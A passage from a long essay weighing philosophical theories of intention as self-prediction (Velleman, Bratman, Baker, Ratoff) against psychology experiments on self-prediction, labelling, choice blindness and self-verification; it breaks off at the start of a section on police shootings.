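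Without the desire for self-understanding, the 2 in the example would be 0, and her expectation would make no difference. Velleman's theory therefore combines prediction with desire. It is even compatible with the Humean theory of motivation, because she can tell from her belief about what she will do which act would keep her intelligible to herself, and her desire for self-understanding gives her a motive to do it. Unusually, this desire isn't for music or anything else the evening offers.

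Velleman later replaced the desire with an aim that works below the level of the person's own wants. In *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, he argues that action as such has a built-in aim, which determines what counts as success in acting. This makes the motive less like an ordinary desire, but it still has the role of one, because something has to favour making the expectation true over giving it up. Byrnes could accept it as another innate drive, alongside Approval Reward.

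### Bills that may not get posted

The theory requires people to believe they will do what they intend. Bratman denied that intention requires this belief. In one example of the kind he used, a man intends to post some bills on his way to work, but he knows how forgetful he is and doesn't believe he will do it. Donald Davidson described a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. He may be making all ten intentionally without knowing whether he is succeeding.

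Velleman and Harman reply that such people intend only to *try*. The Stanford entry raises two problems for this reply. Someone who tries to post the bills and fails hasn't done everything he intended. And if the man may forget the bills, he can't even be confident that he will try.

A more promising defence is that belief comes in degrees. Kieran Setiya has suggested that when people form an intention, they become more confident that they will act on it than they would otherwise be. Before he decided to post the bills, the forgetful man might have thought there was a 5% chance that he would, and afterwards a 60% chance. Holton suggests that a partial belief of this kind might go with a partial intention.

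This saves a link between intention and belief, but it makes it harder to see how the belief could cause the action. If a man acts in order to keep his expectation true, a weaker expectation should presumably motivate him less. Yet someone who doubts that he will remember the bills often does *more* to remember them, such as putting them on top of his car keys. He sees the need for precautions because he doubts himself, and his intention gives him a reason to take them. So his intention persists, and keeps him working to fulfil it, even though he has evidence that he may well fail.

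### The insomniac

A man lies in bed believing that he won't get to sleep, and he realises that this belief is keeping him awake. His expectation fulfils itself, but he doesn't intend to stay awake. Holton uses this case to explain why Velleman's definition also mentions a desire. If the man had adopted the belief because he wanted to stay awake, it would be much more plausible to say that he intended to.

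This gives the right answer about the insomniac. It also means that Velleman relies on desire twice. A general desire for self-understanding helps the expectation move the person to act, and a desire for the particular outcome makes the expectation an intention rather than one of the self-fulfilling forecasts that people dread.

The insomniac's belief worries him, and the worry keeps him awake, much as fretting made the best man stumble. This doesn't seem to be Velleman's mechanism, since the insomniac isn't lying awake so that his night will make sense to him. But staying awake in this way isn't something he does, any more than blushing is, and extending this explanation by worry to acts such as putting a form in a drawer would take a further argument.

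Bratman pressed a related objection he called the problem of promiscuity. If people have a general tendency to fulfil their expectations, it should apply to every expectation. A woman who expects to trip over a step, or to mispronounce a word, should feel drawn to do it. The desire clause in Velleman's definition explains why she doesn't *intend* to mispronounce the word, but not why her desire for self-understanding doesn't move her to fulfil that expectation. The Stanford entry doesn't report a reply from Velleman.

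A defender could say that a speaker who expects to mispronounce a word feels some pull towards the mistake, but that her wish not to look foolish is much stronger. This is possible, and if it is right, people who expect to mispronounce a word should do so more often than equally skilled people who don't expect to, when neither they nor anyone else would mind the mistake. Researchers testing this would also have to rule out worry as the cause of the extra mistakes.

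### Believing without evidence

Before the diner chooses, she may have no more evidence that she will eat the salad than that she will eat the soup. If choosing the salad is coming to believe that she will eat it, she seems to form that belief for no good reason. Grice thought such a theory would make every decision "a case of licensed wishful thinking". He held that people infer what they will do from what they have already decided and what they know of their abilities.

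Velleman answers that the diner may expect to have either the salad or the soup, because she will have excellent evidence for whichever belief she forms as soon as she forms it. She knows that she will have whichever dish she expects to have. Even if everything in her history guarantees that she will order the soup, he thinks she is entitled to expect the salad, because if she did expect it, she would get it.

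The philosopher Rae Langton doubted that people can form beliefs that make themselves true. If a box contained a card that was whatever colour you believed it to be, you would know that any belief about its colour would be correct, but this wouldn't help you arrive at one. You could say "red", but it is hard to see how you would come to believe it. Langton also asked whether it would be right to form such a belief even if you could, since it would seem to have the wrong direction of fit.

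The diner is in an easier position than someone guessing at the card, because she knows that she had soup yesterday and feels like something fresh, and a person like that would order the salad. Velleman can say that this makes the salad the more intelligible choice, but if she had liked the salad less, she would have expected to order something else. Any of several expectations would come true if she adopted it, and in this example her preferences largely determine which one she adopts and then acts on.

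### Ordering the salad

Velleman held that when the diner tells the waiter what she will eat, her sentence can be both a prediction and a prescription, since it both fits the world and shapes it. *Practical Reflection* (1992), a review of Velleman's 1989 book of the same title, argues that she performs two acts, even if in the same instant. She prescribes what she will eat, and then predicts it on the basis of that prescription. If an intention is like her sentence, it should also have two parts, and the part that resembles a desire should come first.

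According to the review, one mental state can have both directions of fit, but only towards different things. When someone judges that a quiet evening would be desirable, the judgement should fit the facts about what is desirable, and the evening should be made to fit the judgement. Velleman's expectation, by contrast, is supposed to both fit and shape the same thing, the diner's behaviour.

The review of *Practical Reflection* also claims that such an expectation can't be true, because a true belief has to depend on facts that already exist. That seems too strong, since the best man's forecast helped to cause his stumble and was surely true. But the claim that the prescription comes first doesn't depend on this argument.

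Suppose the waiter tells the diner that the salad has run out. She stops expecting and intending to have it, although she may still want it. Her intention gives way to this evidence as a belief would. Now suppose that the salad is available and the waiter brings her a steak by mistake. If "I'll have the salad" were only a forecast, she should correct it, as Anscombe's detective corrects his list, but she is more likely to send back the steak.

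So her intention responds to evidence about what is possible, but when things go wrong she tries to change what is on the table. Velleman can accept both observations because he thinks she wants her expectation to come true. The steak is a harder case for anyone who says her intention is only a belief.

### Settling what one wants most

Velleman's account depends on a special motive that everyone is supposed to have. In *The Verdictive Organization of Desire*, Baker argues that people's beliefs about themselves can be self-fulfilling without such a motive.

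Baker starts with a man in a record shop who holds a CD and wonders whether he wants it more than he wants to keep his fifteen dollars. There may be no answer yet. The strength of a desire depends partly on how far it moves a person to act and partly on how it feels, and a desire can be strong in one way but weak in the other. Somebody might be delighted to find her office clean but do nothing to clean it, yet go out in the rain for a cup of coffee she will barely enjoy. Baker finds it unclear which she wants more, because there is no common scale for combining motivation and feeling.

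The man in the shop decides that he wants the CD more. Baker compares him to a judge who must rule whether a park's ban on vehicles covers skateboards. If the law doesn't settle the question, her ruling can make it true that skateboards are banned, because the police and other judges will act on it. She may sincerely think that she is only reporting what the law already said. Similarly, once the man believes that he wants the CD more, he will plan to buy it and use his willpower in favour of buying it. Being disposed to do such things is part of wanting the CD more, so his belief helps to make itself true.

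Baker's account works only if people tend to bring their plans and choices into line with what they think they most want. Baker regards this tendency as part of ordinary rationality, and so as a much smaller assumption than a universal drive for self-knowledge. A judgement about what one most wants also isn't a prediction of what one will do. A man can correctly judge that he wants to give up smoking more than he wants to smoke, and still expect to smoke tonight. Baker therefore avoids the problem of promiscuity, because expecting to trip over a step isn't a judgement about what one wants.

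Langton's objection also applies to Baker, because if a man knows that there is not yet an answer, he has no evidence for one. Baker replies that the man may have to believe something slightly irrational to get on with his life, and that people manage this all the time. Velleman can't easily give the same reply. He thinks that reasons for acting are reasons for having a belief about oneself, so he can't allow a good decision to rest on a bad belief.

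Baker's argument complicates the self-description test. Suppose the woman with the tax forms is torn, and there is no fact about whether she wants more to finish them or to stay on the sofa. She thinks "I obviously don't want to do this today", and that thought settles which she wants more. Her belief about herself has changed her behaviour by changing what she wants. If researchers altered her belief and she started on the forms, they would still have to find out whether they had also altered her desires. Baker's account is less help if she clearly wants the return done and leaves it anyway, because her judgement then has no tie to break.

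### A theory without separate desires

In *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, Ratoff (2023) goes further than Velleman by claiming that desires are beliefs too. On this view, someone who is deciding what to do is trying to predict, from the evidence, what she will do. She has a lifetime of evidence that she acts to bring about certain outcomes for their own sake, such as her own well-being and other people's. She infers that she will do so again, and this belief is her intention.

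Planning then means working backwards from effects to causes. If a woman predicts at midday that she will eat a burrito, the most likely way this will happen is that she walks to the food truck and buys one, so she predicts that too. Working further back, she unconsciously predicts that her muscles will contract in a certain order, and this prediction makes them contract. This last step is close to active inference's account of how a hand reaches a mug. Ratoff thinks that prediction-error theories of the brain, taken at face value, imply his view, though he notes that not everyone who works on them agrees.

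Ratoff has to say which predictions are intentions, since people foresee many things they don't intend. A guest at a party intends to tell a risqué joke and foresees that it will offend the host. Ratoff can't say that she wants to amuse people and doesn't want to offend the host, because he is trying to explain the difference without separate desires. It also isn't enough for the belief to represent itself as the cause of the act. Bratman described a pessimistic actor who believes that he will stumble over his lines because of this very belief, but who doesn't intend to stumble.

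Ratoff therefore adds a condition. To intend an act is to believe that one will do it intentionally, because this very belief puts rational pressure on one to do so. The guest believes that she will tell the joke only if she works out how, so she has to start planning or give up the belief. The offence and the actor's stumble will follow without any planning. This condition separates the cases neatly without mentioning what anybody wants.

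### Where the desire has gone

The guest could also relieve the pressure by dropping the belief that she will tell the joke, which would be just as consistent as planning to tell it. The same difficulty arose for active inference in the example of the hand and the mug. Ratoff answers that the guest should keep whichever belief has better support. If she has more reason to think she will tell the joke than to think she won't plan it, she should plan it.

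Her support for that belief comes mainly from her record of pursuing certain outcomes for their own sake. Ratoff also uses this kind of record to answer an objection. In his example, a reliable seer tells a man that he will murder his father, and that he will do so because the prophecy makes him believe it. If intentions are beliefs, the man seems to acquire an intention to kill just by trusting the seer. Ratoff replies that the man can't rationally form the belief that would be an intention. The man knows that the only things he has ever pursued as ends in themselves are his own interests, the good of others and what morality requires. Killing his father is none of these, and he hasn't inferred the killing as a means to any of them.

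So the record determines which predictions can become intentions, and it favours what the man has cared about. On the ordinary view, his desires do this. Ratoff could reply that he never set out to abolish desires, and that this is what they have turned out to be. But a record of what someone pursued is evidence that something led her to pursue it. A baby crying for milk for the first time has no record, so she must have either a set point, meaning a built-in prediction of being fed, or a drive. Dropping the background desire therefore obscures the question of why people pursue some outcomes and not others more than it answers it.

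Ratoff's theory also makes it hard to see how people could act against their past behaviour. Suppose a man who has neglected his friends all his life decides to start looking after them for their own sake. All his evidence about himself suggests that he won't. Ratoff counts evidence about other people too, so the man might reason that people in general care for their friends, but his own record is surely better evidence about *him*. Ratoff leaves weakness of will and his full account of reasons to a separate paper, so he may have more to say about such cases. Velleman's theory handles this case better, since the man can expect to change as long as the expectation would help bring the change about.

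Velleman's theory also differs from Byrnes's in its implications for unflattering self-images. Pride can make people act only on descriptions they would like to live up to. A desire to understand oneself should work with unwelcome descriptions as well, because an idle Saturday makes sense to a woman who thinks she is lazy. Velleman claims only that self-images are partly self-fulfilling. He says that thinking of oneself as shy can help to make one shy, but that thinking one is Napoleon will not make one Napoleon. He cites social psychology experiments as evidence for the desire to understand oneself. If he is right, someone who convinced the woman that she was conscientious could get her to start on the forms, even if nobody would ever know and she took no pride in it.

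## What happens when people's beliefs about themselves are changed

Psychologists have tested whether people's beliefs about themselves affect what they do. They have asked people to predict their own behaviour, told them what they are like, and misled them about what they have already chosen. Most of these experiments are versions of the self-description test, so they bear on Sotala's claim more directly than experiments on mice or finger movements do.

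Experiments give some support to the claim that self-prediction causes behaviour. Changing what people believe about themselves can change what they do, but the effects tend to be small in large experiments. Most of the experiments also changed what people wanted or how hopeful they were.

### Asking people what they will do

In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman asked students to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and 49% said they would. When someone later asked them to do it, 31% of the group agreed, compared with only 4% of students who had made no prediction. The predictions were far too generous compared with that 4%, but making them brought the students' behaviour closer to what they had predicted, so Sherman called the errors "self-erasing". He also found that predicting how they would respond to a request they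 disliked made people less likely to agree to it.

Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987), in *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*, tried the technique on students at Ohio State University. On the evening before the 1984 presidential election, they phoned 60 students who had registered to vote and checked that they knew where and when to vote. They then asked 32 of them whether they expected to vote, and all said yes. Official records showed that 87% of this group voted, compared with 62% of the 28 students who made no prediction. These percentages leave out four students who claimed to have voted elsewhere. The difference was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant after the usual correction for small samples. A similar experiment on registering to vote, with 62 students, found a difference of about ten percentage points that could easily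 have been due to chance.

The callers had also asked every student who said yes for their most important reason for voting. In *Self-prophecy effects and voter turnout*, Smith, Gerber and Orlich repeated the experiment with a larger group that was more like the American electorate, and tested the prediction and the reason separately. They phoned voters in a New England town just before the presidential primary of March 2000, according to J-PAL's *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States*. Some voters predicted whether they would vote, some gave a reason for voting, some did both, and some did neither. Turnout didn't differ significantly between the groups, and the result was the same for people who had voted often in the past and people who had voted rarely.

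The failure might be because a primary attracts less interest than a presidential election. Nickerson and Rogers also studied a primary, Pennsylvania's Democratic presidential primary in April 2008, and found that self-prediction raised turnout only marginally. Asking people to make a plan worked better. Callers asked what time they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. The benefit came mostly from people who were the only eligible voter in their household, perhaps because couples and families had already made plans together. A plan helps people do what they already intend to do, so this result gives no special role to their expectations about themselves.

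People are also often wrong about whether they will vote. *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly* reports that a meaningful fraction of those who say they will vote don't, and that a large fraction of those who say they won't vote do. If self-predictions worked as commands, most of the people who expected not to vote should have stayed at home.

### How large the effect is

Researchers now use "question-behaviour effect" for any change in behaviour that comes from asking people about it. The largest of the effects on voting might have been luck, so a combined estimate from all the experiments is useful. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests with about 55,000 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.24, where d is the difference between two groups divided by how much people vary within them.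 If half of an unquestioned group floss their teeth, an effect of 0.24 means about 60% of the questioned group do.

Small studies with disappointing results often go unpublished, and when Wood and colleagues corrected for this, the effect fell to 0.15, equivalent to about 56% of people flossing instead of 50%. A second meta-analysis, published in 2016, put the effect at 0.28. The effect seems to depend a good deal on the quality of the experiments, averaging only about 0.07 in trials with a low risk of bias and 0.20 in the others. Across eight tests on voting, the average is 0.06, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

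The averages that Wood and colleagues found, before any correction, varied with the kind of test:

| Kind of test | Number of tests | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction questions ("Will you…?") | 85 | 0.29 |
| Intention questions ("Do you intend to…?") | 15 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour in the laboratory | 44 | 0.38 |
| Behaviour in the field | 72 | 0.17 |
| Healthy behaviour | 37 | 0.29 |
| Behaviour that helps others | 32 | 0.19 |
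| Risky or undesirable behaviour | 18 | −0.05 |

In the first two rows, asking people what they will do had a larger effect than asking what they intend, but the difference wasn't significant when Wood and colleagues compared them directly, so it isn't clear support for self-prediction. The experiments also differed in other ways. For example, those with prediction questions were less likely to add questions about regret or other people's opinions, and experiments that asked about regret had smaller effects. A later analysis of 94 tests found almost no difference, with effects of 0.25 for predictions and 0.23 for intentions.

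Medical researchers mostly regard the effect as a nuisance, because a questionnaire meant only to measure behaviour might change it. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) updated an earlier review of trials because several large preregistered ones had come out. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* describes the changes in behaviour caused by measurement as small.

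### Why a question might work

Suppose a dentist asks a man whether he will floss this week, and he says yes and then does. His answer may have given him an expectation that he then fulfilled. But he may also have wanted the dentist's approval, or wanted to avoid feeling guilty about saying one thing and doing another. Or the question may have reminded him that he wants healthy gums.

Approval probably explains part of the effect, since it is larger for behaviour that other people encourage. The psychologists who developed the technique seem to have thought so too, since the subtitle of *The Self-Prophecy Effect* (Greenwald, Klinger and colleagues, 1988) describes it as "vanity-assisted consciousness raising". But approval can't explain everything. In a 1993 study of more than 40,000 people, asking whether they intended to buy a car raised purchases over the next six months by more than 35%,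 and few people would buy a car to win a researcher's approval. *Questioning behavioural intentions increases both healthy and unhealthy snacking in three studies* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues) tested 302 people at a university in the north of England. Questions about intentions increased unhealthy snacking as well as healthy snacking, although people seeking approval should have avoided unhealthy snacks.

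The evidence on guilt is mixed. Wood and colleagues had raters estimate how uncomfortable people would feel if they failed to do what they had said they would, and these ratings didn't predict the size of the effect. But the raters were only guessing, and nobody had measured how people actually felt. A trial on bowel cancer screening gives more support to guilt as an explanation. After a questionnaire about screening, 97.8% of people returned their kits, compared with 94.5% after an unrelated questionnaire. When the researchers offered £5 for filling in the screening questionnaire, only 94.3% returned them. This may be because people who were paid could tell themselves that they had answered for the money, and so felt less bound by their answers.

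The simplest explanation of the car and snack findings is that the questions act as reminders. A question about cars makes someone who half wants a new car think about it more, and a question about snacks makes someone who likes chocolate think about chocolate. This would also explain why the effect tends to fade with time, though some researchers have found effects up to a year later, when a reminder should have worn off. Wood and colleagues found only weak support for this explanation, and their results contradicted the related idea that questions work best when people can easily picture the behaviour.

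Self-prediction could still contribute, but these experiments are badly designed to test this, because the researchers controlled whether people answered a question but not what they predicted. A man who says he'll floss may have expected to all along, and if the question only brought out that expectation, it didn't change his self-model. Comparing people who predicted yes with people who predicted no wouldn't help, since the first group probably had a stronger desire to floss.

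In 2010 Ibrahim Senay and colleagues had people use the words "Will I" or "I will" before solving anagrams, and those who used "Will I" did better. This is some evidence against the idea that a prediction drives behaviour by being confident, because "I will" should then have worked at least as well. Later studies found a similar advantage for questions in attendance at cervical screening, but not in blood donation.

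### Telling children that they are tidy

Experimenters can directly change what people predict about their own behaviour by telling them something new about themselves. In 1975 Richard Miller, Philip Brickman and Diana Bolen tested this on three classes of ten- and eleven-year-olds in Chicago. For eight days, adults told one class that its pupils were neat and tidy. They told another class that it ought to be neat and tidy, explaining why litter was bad, and left the third alone. The first class then put much more of its litter in the bin than the other two. It was still doing so when the researchers checked again later, but the second class had lost most of its improvement.

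The comparison with the second class makes this experiment more informative than the voting studies. Both classes learned that adults value tidiness, so a wish to please adults should have affected both. Miller and colleagues suggested that telling children they should be tidy implies that they aren't, so a lecture can be less effective because it leads children to see themselves as untidy.

But the tidy class also had a reputation to protect, which the other classes did not. A girl who has heard all week how tidy she is may pick up a wrapper because she would be ashamed to let everyone down. This is the same problem as with the woman who keeps her promises. The researchers also treated whole classes and had only one of each kind, so some of the difference could have come from a particular teacher or a few influential pupils.

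In a second experiment, adults told some seven- and eight-year-olds that they were good at maths or were working hard at it, and urged others to be good at maths or to work harder. The first group's scores improved more. This is hard to attribute to self-prediction, because a child who thinks she is good at maths also expects her effort to succeed, which gives her a reason to keep trying when a problem is difficult.

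### An unflattering label

Either self-prediction or pride could lead people to live up to a flattering label, so an insulting label is a more useful test. In a 1973 experiment by Robert Kraut, collectors asked people at home to give to charity. They told some donors that they were charitable, and some people who refused that they were uncharitable. When someone later collected for a different charity, the people labelled charitable gave more than donors who hadn't been labelled. Those labelled uncharitable tended to give less than others who had refused the first time, but this effect was weaker.

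People don't usually take pride in being uncharitable, so a person who minded the insult might have given more to disprove it. Self-prediction explains why she gave less, since she now had a description of herself that made refusing normal. But she might also have been annoyed with charity collectors after meeting a rude one. Researchers could check this by testing whether the label also reduces other kinds of generosity, such as helping a neighbour carry shopping, where a grudge against collectors shouldn't matter. The effect would also need to appear in a larger experiment before it could count as strong evidence.

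### Being a voter

In a study published in 2011, Christopher Bryan, Gregory Walton, Todd Rogers and Carol Dweck tried to change people's self-descriptions by slightly changing the wording of a survey. They gave registered voters a short online survey the day before an election or on election day. Some read questions such as "How important is it to you to be a voter in the upcoming election?" Others read the same questions with "to vote" in place of "to be a voter". They then checked public records to see who had voted. According to adambrown.info's *Motivating voter turnout by invoking the self*, turnout in California in 2008 was 95.5% among those who read the noun and 81.8% among those who read the verb. In New Jersey in 2009, it was 89.9% and 79.0%.

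These effects are very large for a change of a few words, and people questioned them immediately. In The Monkey Cage's *Fourteen magic words* (2011), Bryan answered questions about the analysis with the raw counts. The California experiment had only 88 participants, and the New Jersey experiment had 214. In California, two of the 44 people who read the noun did not vote, compared with eight of the 44 who read the verb, so the result depended on six people. A critic in Washington Monthly thought the effect was implausibly large given how much campaigning voters already hear, and noted that there was no untreated group. Without one, nobody can tell whether the noun raised turnout or the verb lowered it.

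Alan Gerber and colleagues ran a much bigger test during the 2014 primaries. According to Pacific Standard's *Just How Easy Is It to Get People to Vote?*, they reached 11,099 people in three states with four scripts: the two original ones, a placebo and an ordinary appeal to vote. In 2016 they reported no evidence that the noun raised turnout more than the verb.

Bryan and colleagues replied that this wasn't a fair replication, because few people care about being a voter in an obscure primary. Gerber and two colleagues then repeated the test in higher-profile elections and again found no benefit. In 2019 Bryan, David Yeager and Joseph O'Brien reanalysed the data from the 2014 test. They argued that Gerber's team had found no benefit because of the statistical models it chose, and that more defensible models showed one. The two sides still disagree. Even if Bryan is right that there is some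 benefit, it is probably much smaller than 11 to 14 points, since an effect that large should show up in a sample of thousands under almost any reasonable analysis.

Bryan's objection about obscure primaries also counts against self-prediction as the explanation. If the noun "voter" works by offering people an identity they would like to have, it should fail when the election is too unimportant for that identity to be worth having. But it isn't obvious why the election would have to be important if the noun works by making people expect themselves to vote. The question also asks people how much they want to be voters, rather than telling them that they are.

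Bryan and two colleagues later found that people cheated less when told not to be "a cheater" than when told not to cheat. In this case, the noun described what people were supposed to avoid being. The most likely explanation is that people dislike the thought of being cheaters, which is a desire about the self and doesn't require them to predict their own behaviour.

### Working out what one wants from what one does

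A self-description can also come from a person's own behaviour, and some psychologists think that people discover what they want this way. In his self-perception theory, from the late 1960s, Daryl Bem proposed that when people's feelings are weak or unclear, they infer their attitudes from their behaviour and its circumstances, much as an outsider would. His example was a man who, when asked whether he likes brown bread, says he must, because he is always eating it.

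Bem offered a new explanation of cognitive dissonance experiments. In the most famous one, from 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on tedious tasks, such as turning pegs. They then paid some students $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks had been enjoyable. Later the students rated how much they had really enjoyed the tasks, from −5 to +5. The $1 group's average rating was +1.35, compared with −0.05 for the $20 group and −0.45 for students who hadn't lied. Festinger thought that telling a lie for only a dollar was uncomfortable, and that students reduced the discomfort by deciding that the tasks hadn't been so bad.

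Bem's explanation doesn't need the discomfort. An onlooker who heard someone praise a task for $20 would assume the person did it for the money, but if the payment was only $1, the onlooker might conclude that the person meant it. Bem argued that the student draws the same conclusion from his own behaviour. In 1974 Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper tested this by giving students a harmless pill before they wrote an essay against their own views. Students who expected the pill to make them tense hardly changed their attitudes, apparently because they blamed any tension on the pill. That suggests discomfort matters when people act against a view they already hold. Self-perception may better explain cases such as the bread, where the man has no strong view to contradict.

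The disagreement matters here because, in Bem's theory, a belief about oneself comes first and no wish to feel better is involved. A woman who infers from her idle Saturdays that she doesn't care about her taxes might stop trying to do them, even if she does care.

The basic experimental result is now in doubt, however. In 2024, David Vaidis and many colleagues reported a test of it in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. Some participants wrote an essay against their own view after being told that it was up to them, others wrote the same kind of essay with little choice, and a third group wrote about something neutral. The attitudes of those given a free choice were no closer to the essay than the attitudes of those given little choice. This counts against dissonance theory and almost as much against Bem's, which also predicts a difference, since an act that somebody has to perform is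 little evidence of what she thinks.

Participants who had argued against their own view ended up closer to the opposing view than those who wrote about something neutral, whether or not they had a choice about what to write. They may have persuaded themselves, because someone who spends ten minutes looking for arguments on the other side will probably find a few good ones. In that case, their views changed because they thought about the issue, not because they concluded something about themselves from having written the essay.

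### A choice that nobody made

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues in Sweden used a more direct way to give people a false belief about what they want. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time they explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the woman in the swapped photograph had.

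This effect, which the researchers call choice blindness, also influences later choices. In a 2014 experiment, people who had accepted a swap were more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected when they saw the same pair again. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues found a similar effect on political opinions in 2018. They secretly changed some of people's survey answers to the opposite side, and participants corrected only about half of the changes. When 140 people rated the same issues again a week later, their views had moved towards the false answers. The researchers replicated this result with 232 people.

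These experiments come closer than any of the others to changing only a belief about the self. A false record of what people had wanted was enough to alter what they wanted later. The researchers didn't praise anybody or give them hope, and the face in the trick was no more rewarding than the one the person had picked. The experiments are therefore a good example of how a self-model could shape behaviour without reward determining the direction.

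Other explanations are possible. Participants may have gone along with the experimenter to avoid looking inconsistent, although this is less plausible a week later. They may also have talked themselves into the new view. In Strandberg's first experiment, the shift was considerably larger among people who had to give reasons for the altered answer, so the reasons probably caused some of it. But people who had only confirmed the answer also shifted, and most people would not have looked for reasons to support the opposite view unless they believed they already held it.

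But these experiments changed people's preferences. Someone who chooses the second face the next time does so because she now finds it more attractive. Her false belief about herself caused that desire, and the desire caused her choice. Baker's man in the record shop decided what he most wanted in much the same way. Sotala's lazy person is different because she still wants to do the work she expects to leave undone. Choice blindness also works best on weak preferences, so it probably couldn't convince a thirsty man that he had asked for something other than water.

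### People who choose their critics

William Swann's self-verification theory says that people want others to see them as they see themselves, even when they think badly of themselves. Swann argues that people with a low opinion of themselves often want praise less than others do. If people's opinions of themselves mattered only because they want approval, this group should want praise at least as much as anyone else.

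In a 1992 experiment, Swann, Alan Stein-Seroussi and Brian Giesler told students that two evaluators had read their answers to a personality test. One had supposedly found the student socially confident and the other awkward. The students then chose which of the two to meet. Most students who thought well of themselves chose the favourable evaluator, while most who thought badly of themselves chose the unfavourable one.

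The researchers had students think aloud while they chose, which gives some evidence of their motives. Students with negative self-views who chose the critic tended to say that he seemed to know them, and that it was reassuring to hear something they recognised. Some also gave a practical reason, that a conversation with the critic would go more smoothly because he wouldn't expect them to be charming. People can't always report their own motives accurately, but both reasons have to do with predictability. The students wanted to know that they understood themselves, and some also wanted to avoid disappointing him.

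Swann and colleagues showed in 1990 that people with negative self-views prefer a critical evaluator only after some thought. When students with such views had to choose in a hurry or while remembering a long number, they picked the favourable evaluator, like everybody else. Once they had time to compare the evaluation with their opinion of themselves, they switched to the critic. The attraction of praise seems to come first and fairly automatically.

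A 2010 review by Tracy Kwang and Swann found a similar split across many studies. People with negative self-views tend to feel better after praise, but they find criticism more accurate and are more likely to seek it out. The preference for praise got stronger when there was a serious risk of rejection. In marriages, where the partner has already committed, people with negative self-views seem more committed to a spouse who shares their low opinion of themselves. That last finding is a correlation, and it may partly arise because living with a critical spouse lowers someone's opinion of herself.

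Byrnes's Approval Reward would have trouble explaining these results on its own, because the students turned down approval. Velleman's motive of self-understanding fits the results well. But on both Velleman's account and Swann's, the students are still acting on a desire, either to be understood or to avoid an embarrassing conversation, and they use their self-views to judge which evaluator can satisfy it. The experiments don't show anyone acting on an expectation without a desire. Swann also selected students by their existing self-views and didn't change those views, so some other difference, such as depression or shyness, could explain part of the result.

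### "I lacked the right tools"

Sotala gives an example from therapy. A client who has always thought of himself as lazy comes to think that he wasn't lazy but lacked the right tools for being productive. According to Sotala, this can change many of the predictions he makes about himself and so change what he does. Therapists call this kind of change reframing.

The new sentence probably does help some people, but it changes much more than the client's prediction about himself. It gives him hope, because tools are easier to acquire than a new character. He will also feel less ashamed, so opening his inbox may hurt less. His therapist has shown that she thinks well of him. And he may now have some tools, such as dividing tasks into small steps, that would have helped him whatever he thought of himself.

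Most of the trials that come closest to testing reframing also change how hopeful people are. In 1982 Timothy Wilson and Patricia Linville told first-year university students who were worried about their marks that many students do badly at first and improve later. By the end of the following year, 5% of these students had left the university, compared with 25% of a control group. This reframing is very like Sotala's, since it replaces "I'm not clever enough" with "the first year is hard". But there were only about 40 students, so the difference is only a few people, and the message was explicitly that things would get better.

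A much larger trial, reported by David Yeager and colleagues in 2019, found a much smaller benefit. It involved about 12,000 American pupils, some of whom spent less than an hour learning that people can develop their intellectual abilities. Among pupils with lower marks, the lesson raised the average mark by about 0.1 on a four-point scale. The pupils may have come to see themselves differently, but they also learned that working hard would help, which would give even somebody with no self-model a reason to work harder.

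Therapists have also tested whether patients need to change their beliefs about themselves to get better. In 1996 Neil Jacobson and colleagues divided 150 people with major depression into three groups. Therapists helped the first group only to plan and do more activities. They helped the second group do the same and also taught them to question their negative thoughts. The third group received full cognitive therapy, which includes both of these and also challenges patients' deeper beliefs about themselves. All three groups improved by about the same amount. Patients who had worked only on their activities also changed their negative thinking as much as the others, so a better opinion of oneself may often result from acting differently. With about 50 people in each group, though, the researchers could easily have missed a modest benefit from challenging the deeper beliefs.

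There seems to be no trial that separates a changed self-prediction from a changed hope of success. Such a trial would need to measure how likely a client thinks he is to start a task and, separately, how likely he thinks he is to finish it if he starts. People usually don't distinguish the two. Suppose he believes there is a 20% chance that he will begin his tax return on Saturday and an 80% chance that he will finish it if he does. "I'm lazy" is mainly about the first estimate, and "I'm no good with forms" is mainly about the second. Researchers could try to raise the first estimate to 60% while keeping the second estimate, the unpleasantness of the task and the value of finishing the same. He should then start more often if Sotala is right, but not if hope of success is what matters.

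Researchers could try to change a client's belief about himself with false feedback, as in the choice blindness experiments. For example, they might show him an altered record of the last few months in which he started most of his tasks early but finished the same proportion of them as he really did. He might explain the record by deciding that he had minded the tasks less than he thought, which would also change what he wants. The researchers would therefore have to ask him, before he starts a task, how unpleasant he expects it to be, although the question-behaviour effect means that asking could change what he does.

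## Acting out an outcome one does not want

Most experiments that change people's beliefs about themselves may also change what they want. Sotala's examples of people under extreme stress seem to avoid this problem, because those people do something they clearly don't want to do. He quotes a forum post that calls this "scenario completion", a term the poster had met in military and police psychology. For example, an officer fixates on the possibility of having to shoot a suspect, then fires after the suspect has surrendered. The post compares this with target fixation, in which a driver steers into the obstacle he is staring at.

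At least three explanations could account for what the officer does. The prediction explanation is that he pictures himself shooting and this causes him to shoot, although he doesn't want to. The desire explanation is that fear briefly makes him want to fire more than anything else, and he regrets it a second later. The attention explanation is that he thinks only about shooting, so he never compares it with holding his fire.

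The official reports and experiments closest to Sotala's examples mostly involve people who misjudge what is in front of them. Less dramatic errors, such as bad putts and wrong turns, are better evidence that an idea can produce an unwanted act, but these are errors of movement and have little to do with how people see themselves.

### Firing at someone who has surrendered

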